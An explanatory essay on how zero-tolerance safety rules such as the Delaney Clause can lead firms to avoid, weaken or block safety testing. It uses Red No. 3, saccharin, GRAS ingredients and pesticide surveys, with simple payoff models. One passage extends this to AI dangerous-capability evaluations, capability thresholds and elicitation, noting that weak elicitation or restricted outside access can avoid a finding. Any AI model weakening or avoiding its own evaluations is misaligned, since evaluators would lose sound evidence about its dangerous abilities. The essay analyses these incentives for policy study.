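# Incentives to avoid testing and detection under zero-tolerance safety rules

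## What is a zero-tolerance safety rule, and what counts as a finding?

A zero-tolerance safety rule prohibits a product as soon as someone finds a specified hazard in it, however small the risk and however useful the product. The best-known example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law. It bars any food additive that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds to cause cancer in people or laboratory animals. The US rule on the bacterium *Listeria* in ready-to-eat food is also zero-tolerance. Most safety rules are graded instead, meaning the consequence grows with the risk. A small risk might lead to a warning label, a larger one to a dose limit, and only a serious one to a ban.

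A zero-tolerance rule is simple to state and leaves little room for negotiation, but it can also discourage testing. If a company would lose its product over a bad test result but face no penalty for having no result, it may prefer not to know. Avoiding information because having it would be harmful to oneself is called strategic ignorance. How often firms do this depends partly on exactly what triggers the rule, which is not quite the same as the hazard itself.

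### One dye under two rules

In January 2025, the FDA withdrew permission to use Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye, in food and in drugs taken by mouth. The agency in effect judged the dye twice in its order (Federal Register, 2025).

In one judgment, FDA applied the ordinary standard for colour additives, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Under that standard, FDA considers how much of the dye people consume, what related substances are already in their diet, and what safety margin experts would want when applying animal results to people. The worrying evidence came from two long-term feeding studies, published together in 1987, in which male rats on high doses developed thyroid tumours. The dye appears to cause these tumours by raising a thyroid-stimulating hormone, and rodents are much more sensitive to that disturbance than people are. The dye did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils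 or dogs. FDA estimated the highest American intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no adverse thyroid-hormone effect at 35.8 milligrams. It concluded that tumours in people were unlikely and that the dye met the standard.

FDA reached the other judgment in one step. The dye had induced cancer in male rats and the Delaney Clause covers cancer in animals, so FDA had to revoke the permission "as a matter of law". In its public notice, FDA (2025) said that the available science does not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. It still banned the dye, with deadlines of January 2027 for food and January 2028 for drugs.

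European regulators applied a graded rule to the same dye, which they call erythrosine. They set an acceptable daily intake and, according to Grilli (2011), allowed it only in cocktail cherries, candied cherries and Bigarreaux cherries. A graded rule can thus be strict. It is graded because regulators can tighten or loosen it as the estimate of the risk changes.

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, while risk is the likelihood and amount of harm given people's actual exposure. Red No. 3 is a hazard to male rats fed large amounts of it, but on FDA's account it poses almost no risk to people who eat food coloured with it. A zero-tolerance rule considers only the hazard, so it can treat a smaller risk more strictly than a larger one. Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, compared the sweetener saccharin, which FDA had just moved to ban, with aflatoxin, a mould toxin that it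 tolerated in peanut products as an unavoidable contaminant. By the agency's own estimates, a daily can of saccharin-sweetened drink added between 0 and 4 cases of bladder cancer per 10,000 people, while average consumption of foods with permitted levels of aflatoxin carried a cancer risk of 24 to 110 per 10,000. Merrill, who had been FDA's chief counsel, allows that the difficulty of keeping aflatoxin out of food could explain part of the difference in treatment. But the Delaney Clause also ruled out the kind of inquiry for saccharin that the law permitted for aflatoxin.

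There was a serious argument for a rule that ignores the level of risk. When Congress extended the clause to colour additives in 1960, Arthur Flemming, the secretary responsible for FDA, testified that no one could say with any assurance how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. If nobody can estimate the risk, a rule that depends on estimates makes regulators guess, and a flat ban seems like the honest option. The argument is weaker where estimates are good, but it still applies to the many hazards for which they are poor.

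### What sets the rule off

Under the Delaney Clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, an additive cannot count as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that ingest it. A finding of cancer from other tests also counts if those tests are appropriate for judging the safety of food additives. For other kinds of harm, the same section lets FDA weigh probable consumption and safety factors, and set a maximum quantity or limit an additive to certain foods.

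The key word for incentives is "found". An additive that causes cancer does not trigger the clause if nobody has tested it for cancer, though it may still fail the general requirement that its maker establish its safety. Red No. 3 presumably had much the same chemistry in 2025 as in 1907, when the government first listed it, but people had since learned more about its effects and officials had responded to those findings. By 1990 FDA had accepted that the dye caused tumours in rats, and on that ground it ended the dye's provisional listing for cosmetics and externally applied drugs. The separate, permanent listing for food stood for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned for its repeal.

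A finding is a laboratory result that someone with authority has accepted as formally triggering the rule's consequence. According to Merrill, FDA's scientists have real discretion over whether the conditions of the clause are met: whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones, whether the additive "induced" the cancer or merely aggravated something else, and whether the test was appropriate. Once they decide that the conditions are met, they have no discretion over what follows, however low the dose or great the benefit.

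Because a zero-tolerance rule leaves nothing to argue about once there is a finding, disputes center on what counts as one. In the 1970s, FDA allowed the nutrient selenium in animal feed even though some studies suggested that it might cause cancer. FDA reasoned that the cancers resulted from liver damage that occurred only at higher doses. Defenders of Red No. 3 similarly argued that the dye acted through a secondary mechanism and did not damage DNA. FDA agreed that the dye did not damage DNA but still applied the clause, because the clause does not distinguish between carcinogens that damage DNA and those that do not.

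Positive findings also count for more than negative ones. One commenter argued that tumours in male rats were not enough to invoke the clause. In the Federal Register order, FDA acknowledged that Red No. 3 had caused no cancer in many studies of female rats and other species, but held that these negative results do not "outweigh or negate" the positive ones. The owner of an approved additive can therefore lose the approval because of one more study, and once there is a valid positive result, no number of negative studies will restore it.

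Whether a zero-tolerance rule covers a substance can depend on its measured concentration, so the same substance can pass in and out of the rule's reach as it moves through a factory. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) describes how this worked for pesticides under the law of that time. Regulators set a permitted level for the residue on a raw crop, weighing the residue against the need for an adequate food supply. That permission carried over to the processed food unless the residue there rose above the permitted level. The residue then needed separate approval as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause prohibited carcinogenic additives "in even the most minute concentrations".

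### What "none detected" means

It is tempting to read "zero" as a quantity. In practice it always means that a particular method detected nothing in a particular sample.

The Delaney Clause itself makes an exception for substances fed to livestock. A farmer may give cattle a carcinogenic feed additive if it does not harm the animals and if government-approved methods find "no residue" in the meat. Cooper (1985), in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, points out that no chemist can ever confirm a total absence. Every method has a detection limit, the smallest amount it can detect, and a residue below that limit may or may not be present. Regulators therefore have to decide how sensitive the method must be. FDA proposed that it should be able to detect any residue large enough to give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Below that level, Cooper says, the agency "would not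 care". The proposal, which was not final when he wrote, put a judgment about acceptable risk into a rule meant to exclude such judgments.

A test that detected nothing did not always settle the matter either. In 1977 FDA considered soda bottles made with the plastic acrylonitrile. The first design leaked a detectable trace of the raw chemical into the drink under extreme test conditions. A method sensitive to ten parts per billion detected no leakage from the manufacturer's next design. FDA used the measurements from the old bottle to model leakage from the new one, concluded that some of the chemical must escape, and moved to ban the new bottle. In 1979 a federal appeals court said that the agency had some latitude to disregard clearly harmless amounts when deciding whether a trace counted as an additive at all. For additives that have been found to cause cancer, later courts refused any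 exception for trivial risks.

Detection limits also fall over time. FDA observed in 1982 that chemists could identify many substances at around one part per billion, after detectable levels had dropped by orders of magnitude over two decades. A product can become illegal with no change in its composition because a laboratory has bought a more sensitive instrument.

Whether an inspection finds a hazard depends as much on the sample size as on the instrument. Suppose that a share *p* of a factory's packets carries a dangerous bacterium, and that an inspector tests *n* packets using a test with sensitivity *s*, the probability of detecting a hazard that is present. If there are no false alarms and the packets are independent, the chance that every test is negative is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With one packet in a hundred contaminated, sixty packets tested and a perfect test, that chance is about 55 percent.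 If the test detects the bacterium only half the time, it is about 74 percent. The contamination is the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the test and the number of packets has considerable influence over whether there is a finding.

For an AI model, the counterpart of the feeding study is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can help with or carry out a seriously harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network or building a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this ability from a model's inclination to use it harmfully, so the evaluation measures something close to hazard in the sense above. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires further safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built its safety policy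 around such thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls them tripwires and gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to offer a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A finding would be an evaluation result that places the model at or over the threshold, or close enough for the policy to treat it as there. Shevlane and colleagues list responses that range from studying the problem and changing the training to restricting the release or withholding the model, whereas a zero-tolerance rule would allow only prohibition. "None detected" is at least as hard to interpret here as in chemistry, because a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it more tools. The effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can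 do is called elicitation, and a negative result means little unless the reader knows how much elicitation was done.

### Four behaviours

People who complain that a company "didn't want to know" often fail to distinguish between several kinds of conduct. Suppose a firm sells an approved sweetener under a rule like the Delaney Clause.

The maker of a sweetener might not test its long-term effects at all, so a regulator would have nothing to act on. Avoiding tests is difficult for a new product where the law requires premarket approval, meaning that the maker must show a product is safe before selling it. It is much easier once the product is on sale and the question is whether to run another study.

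A firm might also run an insensitive test, with too few animals, too short a study or a method with a high detection limit. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the firm meant to avoid a finding. Toxicologists feed rats very large doses to make up for the animals' short lives and small numbers, and critics of the saccharin ban thought those doses absurd. A firm that tested a sweetener at low doses in a small study would probably find nothing, but it could say with some justification that it had tested the sweetener as people actually eat it.

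Third, the firm could keep others from testing. It might refuse to give samples to university researchers, or ban safety studies in its sales contracts. This is especially easy for an AI developer, because outside researchers usually need its permission to examine an unreleased model closely.

Finally, the firm might have run a proper study, seen the tumours and hidden the report. That is concealment, a different wrong from avoiding a test, choosing a weak one or blocking other people's, because the firm already holds a result that the law can demand. The U.S. Code, for example, requires anyone petitioning for a food additive to submit "full reports of investigations made with respect to the safety" of it. The other three behaviours leave no such report. A zero-tolerance rule can encourage them without anyone having to hide a result, and a strict duty to disclose may well make them more attractive,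 since a firm can no longer test first and then decide whether to reveal what it found. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a firm that stops a study halfway, after the first few rats fall ill, has avoided a finding and may also be concealing one.

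## When does a firm do better by not testing?

A firm that begins to doubt the safety of its approved sweetener can pay for a new study or choose not to. If the firm cares only about money, it compares its expected earnings with and without the study. The comparison requires six quantities. The values in brackets are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

- *V* is the product's value to the firm, meaning what the firm would lose by withdrawing it (100).
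- *p* is the chance that the product is hazardous (0.2).
- *s* is the sensitivity of the test (0.9).
- *c* is the cost of the test (2).
- *L* is what the firm itself expects to pay, in damages and lost custom, if it sells a hazardous product untested (60).
- *m* is the cost of a fix that removes the hazard (20).

Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm and that a hazard it misses costs the firm the same *L* as one the firm never looked for.

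### The firm's calculation

Without a test, the firm keeps the product and bears the expected cost of the hazard, so its payoff is *V* − *pL*, or 88. With a test, it finds a hazard with probability *ps*, here 0.18. Under a ban, that finding costs the firm the whole product but spares it the damages it would otherwise have paid, a change of *L* − *V*. The gain from testing is therefore

*ps*(*L* − *V*) − *c* = 0.18 × (60 − 100) − 2 = −9.2

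Under a graded rule that requires the fix, the firm pays *m* and keeps the product:

*ps*(*L* − *m*) − *c* = 0.18 × (60 − 20) − 2 = 5.2

The same firm, with the same doubts, buys the test under the graded rule and refuses it under the ban. Its choice depends mainly on *L*, which must be above about 31 for the firm to test under the graded rule and above about 111 under the ban. The price of the test has little to do with the difference, since even a free test would leave the firm 7.2 worse off under the ban.

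The more strongly a firm suspects a problem, the more it gains by testing under the graded rule and the more it loses by testing under the ban. At *p* = 0.5, the firm gains 16 by testing under the graded rule and loses 20 by testing under the ban. The ban therefore discourages testing most when the firm has the most reason to test.

Now suppose that a hazardous product does 300 of harm to society, of which the firm expects to pay only 60, and that the product's total benefit to society is 100, the same as its value to the firm. With 300 in place of *L*, society gains 34 from testing under the ban and 48.4 under the graded rule.

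| | Firm's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 88 | 40 |
| Test under a ban | 78.8 | 74 |
| Test under a graded rule | 93.2 | 88.4 |

Testing is better for society in both cases, but the firm decides whether to test. Under the ban it doesn't test and society gets 40, while under the graded rule it tests and society gets 88.4.

This depends on the harm being large. If a hazardous product did only 5 of harm, testing under the ban would leave society worse off by 19.1, because each finding would remove a product worth 100 to prevent 5 of harm. By FDA's account, Red No. 3 was closer to this case. In such cases, a firm that avoids testing leaves the public better off, but without the test it is hard to know whether the harm is large or small.

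A law can order the firm to test, but under the ban the firm would then prefer a poor test. If *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the firm's payoff rises from 78.8 to 83.6. Under the graded rule, that drop lowers its payoff by the same amount, 4.8, so the firm has some reason to pay for a better test.

### Why free information can hurt

It may seem odd for a rational firm to turn down a free test, because a rational person deciding alone never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Whatever the result, she can still do what she would have done without the evidence. Her best option after each possible result is therefore at least as good as her original choice, so on average she does at least as well. If some result would lead her to a better choice, she expects to gain.

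Suppose there were no safety regulator at all. A firm that found a hazard could carry on selling and expect to pay 60, fix the product for 20, or withdraw it and lose 100. It would choose the fix. The test would be worth 5.2 to the firm, exactly as under the graded rule, which only orders what the firm would have done anyway. If no fix existed, the firm would carry on selling, and a free test would be useless to it but harmless. Under the ban, the firm can no longer choose either of the cheaper options once it has a finding. (It follows that a firm which avoids a free test for this reason would, if the law let it, knowingly go on selling a hazardous product or fix it quietly.)

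*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists "act-state independence" among the conditions of Good's theorem, which means that the decision-maker's choice must not change how likely the various states of the world are. A ban is one of the states the firm has to consider, and if nobody else is testing, ordering the study raises its probability from zero to 0.18.

The same thing happens in many games, which to economists are situations where each player's result depends on what the others do. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. They prove that, unless the allowed changes are limited in advance, almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player has more information and is worse off. Neth,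 in *Rational Aversion to Information*, questions Good's result even for people deciding alone, showing that someone who is unsure whether she will revise her beliefs correctly can be right to refuse free evidence. The sweetener maker, however, could expect to lose from testing even if it trusted its own reasoning completely.

A rule may fail if its writer assumes people will look at information they can decline to see. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2025) study settings in which people can publicly refuse to view information meant for them. They find that a designer who overlooks this can get results far from the intended ones, even when trying to do the best for those people.

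### What a duty to disclose does to testing

Economists have mostly studied a milder rule, which requires the firm to publish what it finds and leaves the response to buyers rather than a regulator. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller can avoid liability under such a rule by disclosing whatever it learns or by learning nothing.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the conclusion, which they call paradoxical, that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. Under a voluntary rule, buyers can therefore assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result, so the seller tests and publishes to avoid that suspicion. Under a mandatory rule, a seller with a result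 would have to publish it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They treat the product as average, and the seller doesn't need to test it.

Real buyers may be less suspicious than this. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Withholding it would have gained them nothing if the other players had always assumed the worst.

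Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that testing is costly and that the cost varies between firms. Buyers can't see a firm's cost, so when disclosure is voluntary, they can't tell whether a silent firm got a bad result or never tested. Testing is then quite attractive, since a firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Under a mandatory rule the firm must publish either result, so the test is worth less to it. An untested firm also does better under the mandatory rule, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result. For both reasons, fewer firms test. Buyers see every test result under a mandatory rule, but there are fewer results to see, so the public may gain or lose overall.

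A duty to disclose test results discourages testing less than a ban does. Polinsky and Shavell prove that a firm that must disclose what it learns about risk still benefits from the information, before subtracting the cost of getting it. The firm can adjust its price to what it learns, and on average it gains more from good news than it loses from bad.

A small example similar to their model shows the difference. Suppose a product earns a profit of (10 − *h*)²/4, where *h* is the harm per unit that buyers expect to bear. The true *h* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Buyers treat an untested product as having *h* = 1, so it earns 20.25. A tested product earns 25 or 16, which averages 20.5, so the test is worth 0.25 before its cost. If regulators ban any product found to have *h* above zero, a tested product earns 25 or nothing, which averages 12.5, so even a free test leaves the firm 7.75 worse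 off than not testing.

If the possible harm is 8 instead of 2, an untested product earns 9. Testing raises average earnings to 13 under a duty to disclose and to 12.5 under the ban. The ban makes little difference because informed buyers would have largely abandoned such a dangerous product anyway. So where buyers understand the risks, a firm gains most from not testing when the ban covers small hazards, which is also where a zero-tolerance rule differs most from a graded one.

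Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. A seller who is allowed to hide bad results will pay for tests in the hope of a good one to show buyers, even when the result has no other use.

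Bar-Gill and Porat show that Shavell's conclusion depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same information. They imagine a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that water under it might damage the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but would have to tell buyers what the surveyor found. Where the point of the survey is to allow repairs, owners with strong suspicions don't hire one, because they want buyers to mistake their houses for better ones. Owners with little to fear do hire one, to set their houses apart. The owners who investigate are therefore mostly those with less reason to. A manufacturer with private doubts about its product is in much the same position as the suspicious homeowner. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic version of this case, letting owners keep quiet would lead to more surveys but wouldn't help, because the bad news would never reach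 the buyers who could have made the repairs.

### Safer products, and firms that test anyway

So far *p* has been fixed, but a firm also decides how much to spend on making its product safe. If the firm cannot escape the test, a ban gives it more reason to spend on safety than the graded rule does. Under the ban, a hazardous product costs the firm *V* if the test catches the hazard and *L* if it doesn't, so the expected cost is *sV* + (1 − *s*)*L*, or 96. Under the graded rule it is *sm* + (1 − *s*)*L*, or 24. A redesign that cuts the chance of a hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth 9.6 to the firm under the ban but only 2.4 under the graded rule. If the redesign costs 8, the firm undertakes it only under the ban.

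The redesign may not be best for society, since repairing the occasional hazardous product for 20 may be cheaper. But some hazards can't be fixed later, and for those the ban's stronger pressure to redesign is quite valuable.

The pressure to redesign weakens as the test becomes less sensitive. At a sensitivity of 0.3, the redesign is worth only 7.2 under the ban, and the firm drops it. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to order the right tests. They point to American rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

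An unavoidable official test can also lead a firm to test privately beforehand. If a private result does not count as a finding and the firm may fix the product before the official test, catching a hazard early replaces an expected loss of 96 with a repair bill of 20. A private test then gains the firm about 11.7, provided it has the same cost and sensitivity as the official one and the two miss hazards independently. The same ban made testing unprofitable when testing was optional. Whether a ban discourages testing therefore depends heavily on whose results trigger it and at what stage.

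Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) rely on a related kind of deterrence in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and can earn it back through a licence whose value depends on evidence of how its system performs. They show when a regulator can design the licences so that every provider that breaks the requirement expects to lose money and stays out, while every compliant provider still enters. In the basic case, each provider knows how its own system performs. A provider that doesn't know must first decide whether to find out, which is the same decision the sweetener maker faces.

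A firm may also test under a ban because *L* exceeds *V*. If *L* were 150, the test would gain the firm 7. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, makes this more likely. If the sweetener maker had to pay the full 300, it would gain the same 34 from testing as society does. Polinsky and Shavell add that a duty to disclose makes no difference to the firm in this case, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. But *L* is often much smaller than the harm. Victims may be unable to prove what made them ill, and Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American tort law lets manufacturers avoid most liability by doing no research.

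Whether a firm does better by testing also depends on whether others might test its product. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, observe that firms have a reason to test their rivals' products, since proof of a violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. If the sweetener maker would lose the product when an outsider discovered the violation, on top of the 60 it already expects to pay, testing under the ban becomes worthwhile once the chance of discovery is a little above one half. Plambeck and Taylor find that testing by the authorities crowds out testing by competitors, so more of it doesn't necessarily raise the chance of discovery by much.

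### What the result depends on

Assuming no false alarms makes the ban look better than it otherwise would. If the test wrongly failed 5 percent of safe products, the firm's loss from testing under the ban would grow from 9.2 to 13.2, while its gain from testing under the graded rule would shrink only from 5.2 to 4.4. The effect is larger under the ban because the firm loses the whole product after a false alarm, rather than just paying for an unnecessary fix.

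In the formulas, *L* is also the same whether the firm never tested or tested and missed the hazard. Testing becomes more attractive if courts are harsher on firms that never tested, and less attractive if plaintiffs can use an old study against the firm. Managers who would hate to hurt anyone can be treated as having a higher *L*, though it's hard to say how much higher. The ban must also cost the firm the full *V*. A firm that can bring back a repaired version loses only the cost of the repair and the delay, so such a ban works more like the graded rule. The firm must also be unable to hide a finding, because otherwise it could test, look at the result and carry on as before.

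The answer depends on whether the firm may sell without testing. Under premarket approval it may not, so its payoff from not testing falls from 88 to zero. Testing under the ban still yields 78.8, so the firm tests, although it would prefer an insensitive test. Whether it wants a second test after approval depends on how sensitive the first one was. After a clean result from the sensitive test, the chance of a hazard is only about 2.4 percent, and a second study at the same price isn't worth buying under either rule. After a clean result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.3, the chance is still about 15 percent. A sensitive second test would then gain the firm 3.4 under the graded rule and lose it 7.4 under the ban. New scientific evidence that raised suspicion about an old, approved product would have much the same effect.

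## Did the Delaney Clause stop companies from looking for carcinogens?

Critics often say the Delaney Clause gave companies a reason not to test their products for cancer. That is true of products already on sale, as in the sweetener maker's case. It is mostly not true of new additives, because a company could not sell one until it had given FDA evidence that it was safe. By 1978, according to Merrill, FDA reportedly required long-term animal feeding studies of any additive that would be added directly to food in significant amounts. A company that skipped the cancer study would have had trouble getting approval even without the clause.

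This requirement had gaps. FDA's regulations never specified which tests it wanted, and it had sometimes made exceptions. It also required less testing for chemicals it expected people to eat less of. For chemicals that migrate into food from packaging, FDA often relied on short-term studies and compensated with a larger safety margin, usually dividing the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals by 1,000 instead of 100. Short-term studies provide little evidence about cancer over a lifetime, so FDA could approve a packaging chemical without anyone having looked for tumours.

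Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, notes from the public record that companies rarely asked FDA to approve an additive that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. This could be true even if no company refused to look for carcinogens. Perhaps few new additives were carcinogens, or perhaps companies tested candidates privately and dropped the ones that gave rats tumours, in which case the clause was working much as its supporters hoped.

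### Products already on the market

Congress exempted many existing ingredients when it began requiring approval in 1958. One exemption covered substances that qualified experts "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and was meant mainly to avoid pointless tests of salt, sugar and other familiar foods. Another covered ingredients that FDA or the Department of Agriculture had already approved. In 1960 Congress let companies keep selling existing colours under a provisional listing while they ran modern safety tests.

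The GRAS exemption is the widest of these gaps, because a company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and doesn't have to tell FDA. If FDA disagrees, it has to prove its case in court. For ingredients without a history of use before 1958, a company is supposed to have the same quality of evidence that FDA would demand for an additive, and that evidence should ordinarily be published. But FDA can't check the evidence if it doesn't know about the company's decision. In 1978 FDA had no complete inventory of the GRAS ingredients in use, and Merrill reports that the agency had found no way to make companies submit the unlisted ones for review.

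In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to explore a rule that would end these private decisions. The government's regulatory agenda, published that September, listed a proposed rule that would require companies to notify FDA. The rule would give FDA its inventory, but would not by itself require companies to run cancer studies.

The Delaney Clause does not apply directly to ingredients that are generally recognized as safe (GRAS), because the law does not class them as food additives. But a convincing cancer study ends that recognition and makes the ingredient a food additive, which the clause then forbids FDA to approve. The seller of an untested GRAS ingredient therefore faced nearly the same choice as the sweetener maker.

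The rule was milder for ingredients that a government agency had approved before 1958. If one of those caused cancer in animals, FDA could restrict it under the ordinary law on adulterated food but did not have to, and FDA had suggested that it might weigh some benefits first. So if the clause itself discouraged testing, companies should have tested their GRAS ingredients less than comparable ingredients with a pre-1958 approval. The comparison would be useful but difficult, because people familiar with the pre-1958 approvals doubted that there were more than 200.

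We do have counts of untested chemicals. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed a list of 8,627 chemicals that FDA regulated or classified as additives, GRAS substances, colours or flavours. Merrill reports that the committee found no toxicity information for 46 percent of them, and enough for a complete risk assessment for only 5 percent. Government laboratories had not filled the gap. Of the 540 chemicals the National Cancer Institute was testing in 1975, nine were food additives, compared with 94 pesticides and other farm chemicals.

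These figures fit the theory that companies were afraid of what they would find, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. The 1984 list included flavours that people eat in tiny amounts and packaging chemicals that barely reach the food, and companies might reasonably have thought that long rat studies of these substances would waste money. The gap was also not limited to food, since manufacturers left many industrial chemicals untested even though the clause never covered them.

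Companies did have some reason to fear testing, though. The biochemist Bruce Ames pointed out in 1984 that the National Cancer Institute had judged 60 percent of about 200 chemicals carcinogenic over eight years of testing. As Ames acknowledged, the institute may well have picked suspicious chemicals, so an ordinary flavouring was presumably less likely to test positive. Still, a manager who saw that figure would have taken the risk of a positive rat study seriously.

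It is also hard to say how much of this fear was due to the clause. FDA barred 14 food constituents as animal carcinogens between the early 1950s and 1977, and Merrill counts only three cases in which it expressly invoked the clause, for saccharin, Flectol H and Chronaline. In his 1988 article, he says FDA relied on the clause four times. FDA officials said in both 1958 and 1960 that a substance that caused cancer in animals could not meet the general safety standard anyway. A company that found tumours in 1965 would therefore have expected to lose its product even if Congress had never passed the clause.

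In the 1970s, regulators came to trust numerical estimates of cancer risk. They could then have found a weak carcinogen safe under the general standard, as FDA in effect did for Red No. 3, but the Delaney Clause barred them from approving it. If the clause had its own effect on testing, that effect was probably strongest from then on and for products with small risks.

### Who found the tumours

Most of the damaging evidence came from outsiders and from mandatory tests, as one would expect if companies avoided optional ones.

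Saccharin had been in use since the early 1900s, and by the 1970s FDA was keeping it on the market under an interim regulation while researchers ran further tests. FDA proposed a ban in 1977 based on a series of animal experiments. In the last of these, a Canadian government study, male rats whose parents had also eaten saccharin developed malignant tumours. American manufacturers could not have prevented that study by refusing to fund it.

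Outsiders also supplied the evidence against six synthetic flavourings that FDA delisted in 2018: benzophenone, ethyl acrylate, eugenyl methyl ether, myrcene, pulegone and pyridine. Environmental and consumer groups had petitioned FDA, citing animal studies by the federal National Toxicology Program. FDA said that the flavourings posed no risk to public health as people used them, but that the clause required it to delist them.

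The same groups had asked FDA to delist a seventh flavouring, styrene. An industry group petitioned separately to delist it, arguing that companies no longer used it in food. FDA granted that petition, so it never had to decide whether styrene caused cancer within the meaning of the clause. The industry makes large amounts of styrene for plastics, and giving up an abandoned flavouring was presumably an easy way to avoid an official cancer finding, though this motive is a guess.

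The evidence against Red No. 3 came from compulsory testing. After the 1960 law, FDA put off any systematic review of the provisionally listed colours for nearly fifteen years. In 1977 it required new studies from industry, including studies of Red No. 3, which was provisionally listed for cosmetics. The resulting rat studies eventually ended the dye's use in food. The same round of testing found that two other dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in animals. Industry had sold all three dyes for decades before it produced these findings, within about ten years of FDA's order.

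A company could still refuse to run safety tests, but it risked losing approval for its product. Red No. 4, a dye once used in maraschino cherries, lost its provisional listing in the mid-1960s after a disputed study in dogs. FDA restored the listing when the cherry producers showed how little of the dye people would eat, then ended it again in 1976 because the petitioners had never run the tests that would have settled the question. The Delaney Clause played no part, because the worry about Red No. 4 was not cancer. The producers got about ten more years of sales without the tests because FDA took that long to penalise them for the delay.

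Two cases suggest that the Delaney Clause did not stop companies from looking for carcinogens. One involved cyclamate, a sweetener that food companies widely used as a GRAS (generally recognized as safe) ingredient before 1970. In 1969 its principal manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, reported that it might cause cancer in animals, which made the product unlawful. Abbott then spent years trying to get cyclamate approved again, but FDA refused in 1976 because doubts remained about whether it caused cancer.

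The other case is acrylonitrile, a chemical in the plastic soda bottles that FDA tried to ban. When FDA approved the bottles in the mid-1970s, its scientists knew of concerns that the chemical might cause cancer in workers, and they knew that industry planned to test it on animals. Early results from that study helped persuade FDA to suspend the approval in 1977, just as Coca-Cola was about to start using the bottles. Worries about workers may explain why the companies went ahead with the study. A firm whose employees handle a chemical every day has reasons beyond food law to learn whether it is dangerous.

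Companies sometimes did produce the evidence that led to their own products' removal from the market. A handful of cases is a poor basis for estimating how often this happened, since we know about all of them through tests that somebody ran. Cases in which a company quietly decided not to study an ingredient would be missing.

The saccharin case also shows that a company might be able to keep selling an additive after a positive result. Diabetics' doctors, dieters and manufacturers protested so strongly against the proposed ban that Congress blocked it within the year, and had renewed the block four times by 1988. The maker of a very popular additive could hope that Congress would rescue it, so it had less to fear from a test than the maker of an obscure flavouring, which had no such hope.

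### What pesticide companies said

The most direct evidence about companies' own expectations comes from the *Survey of Pesticide R&D Directors*, which the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, included in its 1987 study of pesticides. Twenty research directors at major pesticide manufacturers, all involved in planning investment, answered questions about the Delaney Clause. The clause still applied to some pesticide residues in processed food then, and Congress replaced it for pesticides in 1996.

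The survey asked respondents to imagine a new pesticide that had undoubtedly caused tumours in rats or mice and left residues needing approval as a food additive. Most said the chance of approval under the existing law was practically nil. Most put the chance at 50 percent or more if the clause did not exist.

The gap between those answers roughly measures what a tumour finding cost a company. Suppose approval of a pesticide was worth $100 million to its maker. After a positive study, the clause would have reduced the expected value of continuing from at least $50 million to almost nothing. A company therefore had a large incentive to avoid the study if it could do without it.

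The Delaney Clause generally couldn't stop companies from looking for carcinogens. The National Academies' *The Current System*, a chapter of the same 1987 report, lists cancer studies in both mice and rats among the data that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically required, although the agency could grant exemptions. Applicants also had to show whether processing made residues more concentrated, which would trigger the clause. Eighteen of the twenty companies said they routinely ran such processing studies. Two respondents said they would need the same studies whether or not the clause applied.

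The survey covered costs, delays, the chance of approval and plans for research, but not whether anyone had ever avoided or weakened a test. The answers suggest that companies reacted to the clause mainly by changing the product or how farmers used it. Only four said without qualification that they would give up on an approval if the clause blocked it, while all but two said they would look for a way to use the pesticide without leaving residue on the crop. Companies also screened new ingredients early. Fourteen said they would abandon a promising one after three positive tests for genetic damage, though none would after only one.

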